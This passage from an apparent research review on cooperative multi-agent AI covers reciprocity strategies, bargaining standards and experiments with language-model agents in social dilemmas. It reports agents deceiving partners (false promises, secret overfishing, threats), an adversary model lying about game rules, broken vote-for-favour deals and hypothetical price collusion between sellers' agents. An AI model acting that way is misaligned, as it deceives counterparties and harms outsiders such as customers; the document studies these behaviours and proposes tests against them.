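|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 2, 2 |
| 2 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 3, 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 3 |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | 3, 0 |

Each player keeps copying the other's last move, so they take turns defecting until one of them makes another mistake. That second mistake is as likely to start constant mutual defection as to restore cooperation. Over a very long game with occasional mistakes, both players average 1.5 points instead of 2. According to *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas*, two players who move at random also average 1.5.

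Column's retaliation in round 3 isn't in its own interest. With γ at 0.9, the alternation is worth 15.8 points to Column, while steady cooperation is worth 20, as calculated earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is why tit-for-tat is generally not subgame perfect.

The usual repair is *generous tit-for-tat*, in which a player forgives each defection with a fixed probability, say one-third. After a mistake, the players need three rounds on average to return to cooperation, counting the mistake itself. If each player makes a mistake in 1% of rounds, two generous players average 1.97 points per round.

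Forgiveness also benefits partners who defect on purpose. Against a constant defector, the generous player averages 0.67 points instead of 1, and the defector gets 1.67. If the generous player forgave more than half the time, the defector would average more than the 2 points it could get by cooperating.

Predictable forgiveness is easier to exploit. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so a partner can defect every other round and average 2.5 points while the agent averages 1. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) presents a deterministic rule that corrects mistakes and still prevents repeated exploitation. The paper assumes that players sometimes make the wrong move but always know the payoffs.

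Another strategy, win-stay-lose-shift, cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects if they didn't. After Row's mistake, both players defect once and then cooperate again. But against a constant defector, this strategy alternates between cooperating and defecting. It averages 0.5 points and the defector averages 2, so the defector has no reason to change.

Generous strategies can survive competition, but they aren't guaranteed to. In *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) calculated which simple strategies would spread when players sometimes make mistakes. Populations settled into one of a few states, including one where everyone always defected, one where everyone played Grim, and one with a mixture of cooperative strategies, of which Forgiver was the most common.

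Tit-for-tat finished 14th of 50 in a later tournament closely modeled on Axelrod's, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One of the two highest scorers, Omega Tit for Tat, checks whether the players are stuck taking turns defecting, and cooperates if they are.

In a Markov game, an agent can also wrongly conclude that its partner defected. When Stastny and colleagues used amTFT, long simulations made its estimates of a partner's gain vary so much that it punished partners that had not defected. The researchers switched to comparing immediate rewards, which is more reliable but would miss harm that appears only later.

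### Partners who don't come back

Retaliation deters only players who expect to meet the agent again. In the example matrix, even Grim's permanent punishment fails if the next meeting is worth less than half as much as this one.

If an agent always plays the same partner and values each round at 0.9 of the last, that value is well above the limit. But if each agent meets one of ten possible partners at random every round, and punishes only those who have defected against it, its next meeting with the same partner is worth, on average, only 0.47 of the present one. This is below the limit, so the agent does better by defecting.

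Reputation can sustain cooperation without repeated meetings, because other players can punish a defector. It worked less well than repetition for the language models in CoopEval, and it depends on players agreeing about who has behaved badly. Suppose Ann sees Bob refuse to help someone, but Carl doesn't see it. Ann then refuses to help Bob. Carl still thinks well of Bob, so he thinks badly of Ann. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains that such disagreements can multiply when players judge one another privately from noisy information. Eight well-known social norms that support cooperation when reputations are public are less effective then.

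A public record avoids this problem. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) worked out which norms remain stable with a public record even if players sometimes make mistakes (*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*). But owners would still have to trust whoever keeps the record.

An agent can also try to judge a new partner quickly. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, an agent called the Bayesian Reciprocator plays varied games and updates its beliefs about whether its partner is selfish, altruistic or a reciprocator like itself. It often recognises selfish players after a few interactions, which limits its losses in a long relationship but doesn't help if the players meet only once.

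### Large groups

In a group, withdrawing cooperation can punish other contributors as much as the free-rider. Suppose one player stops contributing in the public goods game with four players and a multiplier of 1.6. If a second player stops in response, the free-rider's payoff falls from 2.2 to 1.8 and the two remaining contributors' payoffs fall from 1.2 to 0.8, so each loses 0.4. The player who withdrew gains 0.6. To the others, the withdrawal looks just like more free-riding, and if they respond by withdrawing too, everyone ends with 1.

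Group size has little effect on the incentive to contribute. If one defection ends all contributions forever, a player in the four-person game gains 0.6 by free-riding once and loses 0.6 in every later round. Contributing is therefore worthwhile if γ, the value of each round relative to the one before, is at least 0.5. With 40 players and the same multiplier, γ must be at least 0.62.

Mistakes are a much bigger problem in large groups. If each player accidentally fails to contribute in 1% of rounds, somebody fails in about 4% of rounds in a group of four and in a third of rounds in a group of 40. Cooperation would survive these mistakes if players overlooked a few missing contributions, but a few players could then free-ride permanently.

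The best reply is to punish only the free-rider. Le Gléau and colleagues point out that an agent can't do this if it treats the rest of the group as a single opponent, so their agents choose separately how much to cooperate with each player. This works when an agent can choose whom to help, for example by collecting a coin of a particular colour. Contributions to a common fund benefit everyone, so its members would need a different penalty, such as a fine or exclusion.

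### Players who can't mirror each other

Reciprocity also requires that players have something to offer in return. Suppose Row can give up 1 point to give Column 5, but Column can do nothing for Row. An agent trained on shared reward would help, because helping raises the total by 4. With reciprocity alone, Row's owner has no reason to have Row help, so the owners would need a contract in which Column's owner pays for the help.

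When a recipient can't repay the giver directly, other players can sometimes complete the exchange. In an example from Le Gléau and colleagues, four agents own different kinds of goods, and an agent's first item of a kind is worth 4 points, the second 3, the third 2 and the fourth 1. An agent with four items of a kind can give one to an agent that has none, losing 1 point while the other gains 4. The recipient may have nothing the giver needs, but it can help a third agent, which helps a fourth, which helps the first. If one of them defects, the other three may still find a smaller, less profitable circle.

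Even when two players can help each other directly, the exchange may be uneven. If Row's help is worth 10 points to Column and Column's help is worth 2 to Row, the players have to decide how much help Column owes in return. This question doesn't come up in a symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, because copying the partner's move is already an even exchange.

### Disagreement about what counts as cooperation

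Stastny and colleagues call a game a *bargaining problem* if it has several Pareto optimal equilibria and the players prefer different ones. Some bargaining problems have an obvious solution. If two players can get either 3 and 2 or 2 and 3, they can choose by tossing a coin that both can see, which gives each 2.5 on average. Every impartial standard of fairness recommends this.

Their asymmetric game, in which the players get 4 and 1 or 2 each if they choose the same option and nothing otherwise, has no such solution. Different standards recommend different outcomes:

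| Standard | What it maximises | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The sum of the payoffs | 4 | 1 |
| Egalitarian | The smaller payoff | 2 | 2 |
| Nash | The product of the players' gains over no agreement | 3 | 1.5 |

The players can reach the Nash outcome on average by using each option half the time. All three standards are impartial, and none selects an outcome that could be improved for both players. If one owner multiplied all its payoffs by 10, the Nash standard would still select the same choices, but the other two might not. When there is more to share, only the egalitarian standard guarantees that no one ends up worse off.

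A conditional cooperator needs a standard to judge whether its partner is cooperating. Both amTFT and CCC use the sum of the players' rewards. Peysakhovich and Lerer call this a natural choice in symmetric games like theirs, but acknowledge that people also care about inequality and social norms.

The consequences are clearest in an earlier draft of the work on bargaining problems. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, trained agents separately and then paired them in the asymmetric game. Some were amTFT agents that aimed for the highest sum, and others were amTFT agents that aimed for a high sum with a penalty for inequality. The rest used LOLA, the opponent-shaping method, which has no explicit standard:

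| Separately trained agents | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Both aim for the sum | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both penalise inequality | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Both use LOLA | 1.30 | 0.70 |

LOLA agents that had trained together averaged 2.69 and 1.34. Different pairs had settled on different outcomes, so agents from different pairs often failed when matched with each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, LOLA agents from different pairs still cooperated.

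Mismatched amTFT agents also clashed in Stastny and colleagues' version of Coins, where two coins appear at a time. The players must step on one coin together to collect it, and only the player of the matching colour can collect the other. Their total reward is highest if they always collect the joint coin, but this benefits one player more. A fairer plan lets the disadvantaged player sometimes take a coin of its own.

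They scored each pairing on a scale where 1 is the best possible result by either standard and 0 means that nobody collects anything:

| First player's standard | Second player: sum | Second player: less inequality | Second player: accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Less inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Accepts either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Disagreement did great harm in one arrangement, where the score was 0.12, but none when the players swapped standards. This is probably because the conflict appears only when the disadvantaged player is the one concerned with inequality. That player then takes coins for itself, and a partner that tries to maximise the total reward treats this as defection. The punishment was severe because Stastny and colleagues had changed amTFT to punish by minimising the partner's reward instead of just playing selfishly.

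Their remedy is an agent that accepts more than one standard. It starts with one, picks again from its own list if its partner's behaviour fits another, and punishes only what it judges to be real defection. In the worst case above, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 when the second player was flexible, and to 0.91 when the first player was.

Flexibility also invites exploitation. In the draft, Stastny and colleagues let agents announce which standards they accept before playing the asymmetric game. If their lists overlap, they pick a shared standard at random. The owners' choices then lead to these payoffs:

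| | Second accepts only equality | Second accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| **First accepts only the sum** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **First accepts either** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

When owners choose how flexible to make their agents, they face a new dilemma with the structure of Chicken. Each owner does best to insist if the other is flexible, and to be flexible if the other insists.

Better design can make a clash between two stubborn agents less damaging, but only up to a point. Suppose the first player insists on maximizing the sum and the second insists on equality, which gives the first player 2 points. If the second player's policy gave the first more than 2 in a clash, the first would gain by insisting, and equality would no longer be an equilibrium. The first can therefore get at most 2 and, by the same reasoning, the second can get at most 1. An agent that concedes more than this to avoid a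 breakdown can be exploited.

The remedy also requires the designer to write a list of standards and the agents to know each other's rewards. Owners could avoid the problem by agreeing on a standard beforehand, though they may disagree about that too.

Language models can talk before they act, and they rarely fail to reach a deal. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), pairs of models reached agreement in 96.2% of 160 negotiations. But only 0.7% of the agreements were Pareto optimal, and the average deal lost 20.5% of the available joint value. Both sides wanted the same outcome on one issue, yet 76.6% of the deals didn't include it.

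An equal split isn't a reliable fallback either. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) found that models requested equal amounts of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds. Nearly half of those rounds had suboptimal outcomes because the models' projects needed different amounts. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), GPT-5.4 and a Claude model each reached deals that were both efficient and fair only about 8% of the time.

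### Extortion

The extortioner described earlier returns its partner's cooperation 60% of the time and never cooperates after a defection. In the long run it therefore cooperates 0.6 times as often as its partner, whatever the partner does. In the example matrix, this means that its earnings above 1 point are always seven times its partner's:

| Partner | Extortioner's average | Partner's average |
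|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving one-third of defections | 1.78 | 1.11 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |

This is a *zero-determinant strategy*, a type that William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered. Tit-for-tat keeps the extortioner from getting ahead, but cooperation collapses. Generous tit-for-tat keeps some cooperation going, but the split is unequal. In both cases the extortioner would get 2 points by cooperating, so a selfish extortioner that learns this will stop extorting. Extortion therefore works best against a partner that gives in before the extortioner does.

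### Should a reciprocator exploit unconditional cooperators?

Some conditional cooperators exploit partners who never retaliate. If win-stay-lose-shift defects by accident against an unconditional cooperator, it gets 3 points and keeps defecting. Tit-for-tat goes back to cooperating, because it can't tell an unconditional cooperator from another tit-for-tat player.

The philosophers David Gauthier and Peter Danielson proposed rules that differ on this point. Gauthier wanted to show that moral constraints can follow from rational self-interest. Both rules require players to see how others would respond to them, which Gauthier calls *transparency*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them:

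- **Gauthier's constrained maximisation:** cooperate if the other player would cooperate in return, and otherwise defect.
- **Danielson's reciprocal cooperation:** cooperate if the other player would cooperate in return *and* would defect if you defected. Otherwise, defect.

In the example matrix, Gauthier's and Danielson's rules each get 2 points when paired with themselves or each other, and 1 against a constant defector. Against an unconditional cooperator, Gauthier's rule gets 2, while Danielson's gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with 0. A team-trained agent in this matrix cooperates unconditionally, so Danielson's rule would exploit it.

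Danielson's rule gives its owner at least as high a payoff against all these opponents. A purely self-interested player therefore has no reason to spare the unconditional cooperator, although exploiting it lowers the combined payoff from 4 to 3. Exploitation may even help protect cooperation in a population. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* notes that unconditional cooperators can spread among tit-for-tat players, and once they are common, defectors can easily exploit them.

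Finding out who will never retaliate is risky. The Bayesian Reciprocator was slow to distinguish altruists from reciprocators, because both start by cooperating. An agent could test its partner by defecting, but a partner playing Grim would then never cooperate again.

Danielson treats the rules as programs that a designer chooses, which avoids the question of why a player would keep to its announced intention when it could gain by breaking it. But if each program must determine the other's move before making its own, neither may ever move. Danielson built approximations of both rules that do cooperate with programs that follow the same rule. *Rationality, Transparency, and Evolutionary Selection* argues that complete transparency is logically inconsistent, but that partial transparency can still support conditional cooperation.

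### When does each approach do better?

Whether an owner should choose a team-trained agent or a conditional one depends largely on how many partners are selfish. If every partner is either selfish or the same kind of agent as the owner's, the conditional agent is the better choice once more than about 11% of partners are selfish, based on the scores from Lerer and Peysakhovich's Coins tournament. In the risky version of Pong that Peysakhovich and Lerer tested, the threshold for amTFT, a conditional agent, is about 12%.

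Other features of the setting can matter more than this percentage:

| Setting | Approach that does better | Why |
|---|---|---|
| One owner, no outsiders | Shared reward | The owner receives the total, and mistaken punishment would only reduce it |
| Two owners whose agents meet repeatedly and can see each other's moves | Conditional cooperation | Each agent can make defection unprofitable |
| A single simultaneous move with a stranger | Neither | Shared reward is exploitable, and the agent has no chance to respond |
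| A large group with a common fund and a few free-riders | Shared reward for the total, neither for each owner | Withdrawal hurts contributors, but each owner still gains by free-riding |
| Help that the recipient can't return | Shared reward under one owner, payment between owners | The helper has nothing to gain from reciprocity |
| Owners with different ideas of fairness | Neither, without a common standard | Shared reward assumes that everyone accepts the sum, and conditional agents may punish each other |
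| One owner's team dealing with outsiders | Shared reward within the team, conditional cooperation outside it | Teammates don't need deterring, but outsiders may |

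## What does this mean for AI agents that act for different owners?

The owner of a language model agent rarely trains the model. The owner picks it and writes its instructions, but the developer has already shaped how it treats other players. In recent experiments, models from different developers behaved very differently in the same dilemma, and some wasted their own payoffs without helping anyone.

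### How do current models behave?

Models that reason at length before answering may cooperate less than models that answer directly. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each copy had 20 points a round to keep or contribute, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. Each round, the copies also chose whether to join a group whose members could use another 20 points to reward or punish one another. The prompt gave the rules but no goal.

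GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, which answer directly, never contributed 5 points or fewer. The reasoning model o1-mini did so 69% of the time, and o1-preview 51%.

The evidence that reasoning itself causes free-riding is weak. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI and are now old, and two of the five versions had only one run each. One model, o3-mini, contributed more on average at high reasoning effort (12.6 points) than at low effort (9.3), and it never free-rode at medium effort. At high effort, o3-mini averaged 37 points a round, less than the 40 it would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Contributions raise the group's total, so punishment must account for the loss.

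Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, found even larger differences between developers. Five copies of a model played 20 rounds with the same endowment and multiplier, and the prompt told each to maximise its own earnings. In the simplest version, agents could neither talk nor punish. The payoffs in the last column follow from the average contributions:

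| Model | Contributed something | Average contribution (out of 20) | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 12.0 | 27.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 10.0 | 26.0 |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 9.95 | 26.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% | 8.44 | 25.1 |
| Grok 3 | 16% | 1.52 | 20.9 |
| Qwen Plus | 0% | 0 | 20.0 |

Seyedin and colleagues count any contribution above zero as cooperation, so Claude gets a perfect score. But Claude's groups got only half of the gain possible from full contribution, which would have earned each agent 32 points. The ranking is also uncertain, because in a second experiment, again without messages or a manager, Gemini contributed something only 55.5% of the time.

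A group can also reach its goal and still do badly. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five smaller models of the kind a company might run in large numbers. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the total falls short of 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with a known probability. If the players reach the target by contributing equally, each gives 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps an average of 40 units multiplied by the chance of escaping the catastrophe. The target is therefore worth reaching only if the risk is above 50%.

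The first three columns below describe games among six copies of a model, with risks from 0% to 100%. The last column describes games in which the model joined five scripted players who never contributed. The model could not reach the target alone, so anything it contributed was wasted.

| Model | Units contributed at zero risk | Games reaching the target | Average payoff (best possible: 25.5) | Units wasted beside non-contributors |
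|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 | 8.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 | 29.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 | 30.7 |

Gemini and Grok both reached the target every time, but Grok kept only a quarter as much because it went on contributing after the group had enough. Four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk, which benefits nobody. An agent might reasonably contribute for a few rounds to find out what its partners will do, but Qwen and Grok each contributed more than 11 units after the target was out of reach.

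Most of the models seemed to contribute an equal share out of habit. When Huynh and colleagues asked which plan would earn more at a given risk, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly, yet they contributed about the same amount at every positive risk.

The original prompt didn't tell the agents what to aim for. When Huynh and colleagues told them that only their own cash payoff mattered, Claude's contribution at zero risk fell to 0.3 units and Gemini's to 1.4, while Grok still contributed 36.7. Under this instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at a 10% risk (7.7 units) to contributing the equal share at a 90% risk (20.1). An owner's instructions can therefore change how much a model cooperates, but not reliably.

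### Why can't one developer settle how a mixed group behaves?

Even if a developer trains its model to contribute its fair share, the group can still fail because of one agent that doesn't. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite already contributes its fair share almost perfectly, but when Huynh and colleagues replaced one of six Gemini agents with Qwen3-235B, the group reached the target of 120 units in only 11 of 30 games. If everyone contributes 2 units a round, the group has 108 after nine rounds and needs 2 more from each player. Qwen usually contributes nothing in the last round, which leaves the total at 118.

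At a 90% risk, each Gemini agent then keeps an average of 2 units instead of 20. Qwen keeps 2.2, so it saved 2 units but lost almost 18. This is a failure of coordination because Qwen loses too. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok could make up for Qwen's shortfall because they contributed more than they needed to.

However, contributing extra can lead other agents to free-ride. Most models contributed less when their group had more Grok agents. In a group with five Grok agents, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units. Grok's extra contributions benefited Luna's owner and left Grok's owner with less.

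A deliberate defector can do much more damage. In *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025), four agents shared a resource, such as a fishery, that collapses if they take too much. With four cooperative GPT-5-mini agents, the resource lasted all 12 rounds in every run. When one of them used an uncooperative strategy, such as secret overfishing, false promises or threats, it lasted that long in only 20% of runs, and the average amount each agent collected fell from 120 to 55.

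Cooperative agents can also improve a mixed group. Seyedin and colleagues found that Qwen Plus never contributed when it played with copies of itself. When it played with four Claude agents and all of them could talk, it almost always contributed something, even though there was no manager to punish it. But in groups that contained both Qwen and Grok, the two drifted towards contributing nothing.

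Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, review models in which a small fraction of agents that always cooperate can stabilise cooperation in a whole population. They add that this depends on how strongly players favour strategies with higher payoffs. Such models usually treat artificial agents as independent, but real agents may act together for companies with competing interests.

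Owners' choices can also change the mix of models. Huynh and colleagues simulated a population in which agents copy whichever model earns more. With six agents, all in one group, selection favoured Qwen, because whoever contributes least earns more than the rest of the group. At a 90% risk, groups met the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% when models were picked at random. With 30 agents in randomly mixed groups, selection favoured Gemini at risks of 50% and 90%, because a model that makes its own groups fail then has to compete with members of groups that succeed.

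A developer controls none of these conditions. It can train its own model to cooperate, but other developers train the partners, and owners decide which models to use and what to tell them.

### What does an agent owe its owner and the other side?

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) uses the term *principals* for the people and companies that Claude acts for. It says Claude should follow their instructions within limits and also care about the wellbeing of other people involved. In a negotiation, Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" without representing that party's interests.

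Anthropic applies the same distinction when the other party is an AI agent. In one of its examples, Claude negotiates for one person with an agent that represents someone else. That agent may be another copy of Claude, in which case the two copies are on different sides even though one company trained both. Claude should be courteous if the other agent is, may become suspicious if it acts in bad faith, and need not follow its instructions. This resembles conditional cooperation, although it concerns how Claude treats the other agent and not how they divide the gains.

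The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* limits a model to goals that follow from its instructions and from the Spec itself, so it may not take on others, such as enforcing morality. An agent would probably break this rule if, without being told to, it gave a stranger's payoff the same weight as its user's.

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should not mislead users, developers or third parties, either by lying or by withholding important information, unless an explicit instruction overrides this default. OpenAI warns that using its models to mislead others may violate its usage policies, and acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

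Both companies' rules therefore differ from shared reward. The agent works for its owner and owes the other side honesty, or at least honesty by default, but not equal concern. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality "at a very broad level". A developer that trained every customer's agent on the sum of all customers' payoffs would face a similar difficulty, because it would have to decide how to weigh one customer's gain against another's loss.

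Honesty can sometimes produce cooperation even when neither agent values the other owner's payoff. Suppose two agents can talk before playing the example matrix once, and neither will make a promise it intends to break. Row's agent offers to promise cooperation if Column's agent does the same. Both promise, both cooperate, and each owner gets 2 points instead of 1.

This works only if each agent has good reason to believe the other, and a published default isn't enough when an owner can override it in private.

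Models' promises are not yet reliable enough to trust. Seyedin and colleagues let agents elect a manager who could hand out rewards, and some agents privately offered favours in return for votes. Both sides kept their word in only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace. When punishment was public, Claude and GPT-4o never contributed much less than they had announced. When the manager could punish anonymously, Claude did so in 2.0% of cases and GPT-4o in 2.4%. With only five runs per condition, differences this small may be due to chance.

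### How should developers test an agent before it meets other owners' agents?

Scores with copies say little about safety, and scores against defectors say little about teamwork. A useful test needs four kinds of partner. It should report every result in original payoffs, because that is what the owner receives:

| Partners | What to report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the agent | The owner's payoff and the best possible payoff | To find out whether the agent can cooperate and how much it wastes |
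| Defectors | The owner's payoff, minus what a selfish agent would get in the same position | To measure exploitability |
| Unfamiliar cooperators | Both sides' payoffs, compared with those of an agent trained for these partners | To find incompatible habits |
| An adversary trained to exploit the agent | The owner's loss, the adversary's gain and the amount of training | To find weaknesses that fixed partners don't look for |

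**Games between copies of the same model** provide a baseline for the other games. In the experiments by Kulshreshtha and colleagues, groups of Mistral-7B agents exhausted the resource after about one round whether or not they included a defector. A test that measured only the effect of adding a defector would make Mistral-7B look robust, even though its groups failed to cooperate without one.

The number of defectors should vary, because a group that copes with one may collapse with two. Some defectors should hide what they are doing. Kulshreshtha and colleagues used a language model to draft several plans for the uncooperative agent and pick the best, partly by how persuasive and hard to detect the agent's messages would be. The program then revised the plan after each round. Agents that simply took too much destroyed the resource fastest, and those that lied about their intentions did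 so more slowly.

**Unfamiliar cooperators** should include models from other developers, since copies of the same model share habits that other models don't. Melting Pot's tests showed how much trained agents can lose with unfamiliar partners that cooperate, and the Gemini groups that failed with one Qwen agent show the same weakness in language models. The partners' payoffs matter too, because an agent that takes advantage of cooperators may earn its owner more while breaking the developer's rules on how to treat the other side.

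Testers should train an adversary against the agent, because a defector that follows a fixed plan can miss the agent's worst weakness. GPT-OSS-120B lost to a much smaller model that had trained against it and learned to lie about the rules. The adversary should train to maximise its own payoff, as a selfish owner's agent would, and testers should also try one that trains to maximise the agent's loss. If the selfish adversary ends up cooperating, that is good evidence, though not proof, that the agent makes cooperation more rewarding than defection.

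Testers should also vary the stakes and the instructions. If Huynh and colleagues had tested only at high risk, where paying an equal share is the best plan, they would have mistaken a habit of paying it for good judgement. They also recommend checking for contributions that can't affect the outcome. An owner's real instructions will probably mention the owner's interests, so a test with a neutral prompt may overstate how cooperative the agent will be.

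An owner can weight its agent's results by how often it expects the agent to meet each kind of partner. If the agent earns 2 points with cooperators and 0 with defectors, and one partner in ten is a defector, it will average 1.8. The agent's result against an adversary should stay separate from this average. Once other owners know that an agent has a weakness, they have a reason to seek out that agent, so adversaries won't stay rare.

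### What do the main research agendas add?

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) organises the field around four things that help agents cooperate: understanding one another, communicating, making commitments and having suitable institutions. The four tests measure results, so they can show that an agent failed with a new partner, but not which of these aids to cooperation was missing. For example, the agents in the Gemini and Qwen groups could not talk, so repeating the games with messages would show whether communication solves the problem. Repeating them with enforceable contracts, as CoopEval did, would show whether commitment does.

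*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Tests with unfamiliar cooperators can reveal miscoordination, and tests with defectors and adversaries can reveal how an agent fares in conflict. But none of the four tests would reveal collusion. Two sellers' agents that keep prices high would score very well with copies, resist a rival that undercuts them, and earn their owners excellent payoffs. To detect collusion, testers also have to measure what happens to people outside the game, such as customers.

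OpenAI's Spec requires models to operate within the law, which would rule out much of this behaviour if models always complied. But an agent might learn to keep prices high without discussing them with its rival, so a rule about its instructions or messages cannot replace measuring the prices.

### Where shared reward is still the right tool

Shared reward suits agents that work for one owner, such as the warehouse company described earlier, because the owner receives the total whichever agent earns it. The agents may be a company's delivery robots, or language models that another model has given parts of a task. When one Claude model directs other copies, Anthropic treats it as their operator or user, so they all ultimately work for the same principal. OpenAI similarly requires any agents that its model delegates to, directly or through other agents, to stay within the limits the user agreed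 to.

The sum of the agents' scores can still differ from what the owner gains. If two sales agents each get credit for the same $100 sale, their scores add up to $200, but the company receives only $100. Training on that sum would encourage both agents to work on the same customer. The reward should therefore count each result once, at its value to the owner.

The agents also need a different policy for outsiders. A delivery robot should give way to a teammate with a more urgent parcel, but if it does the same for every rival that claims to be in a hurry, rivals will learn to make that claim. Under a related safeguard in Anthropic's rules, its language model Claude should treat instructions in another agent's output as information, not commands. This applies even to reports from the agents Claude directs, so an outsider who deceives one of them doesn't automatically gain control of the rest.

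One platform can run all the agents even when they act for different owners. For example, it might provide pricing agents for hundreds of competing shops and be able to read every agent's reward. But each shop keeps its own profits, so a shared reward could make one shop lose money for another's benefit, or lead them all to raise prices together. The platform would need the shops' consent to sacrifice one shop's profits for another's, and would risk breaking competition law if the agents raised prices together.
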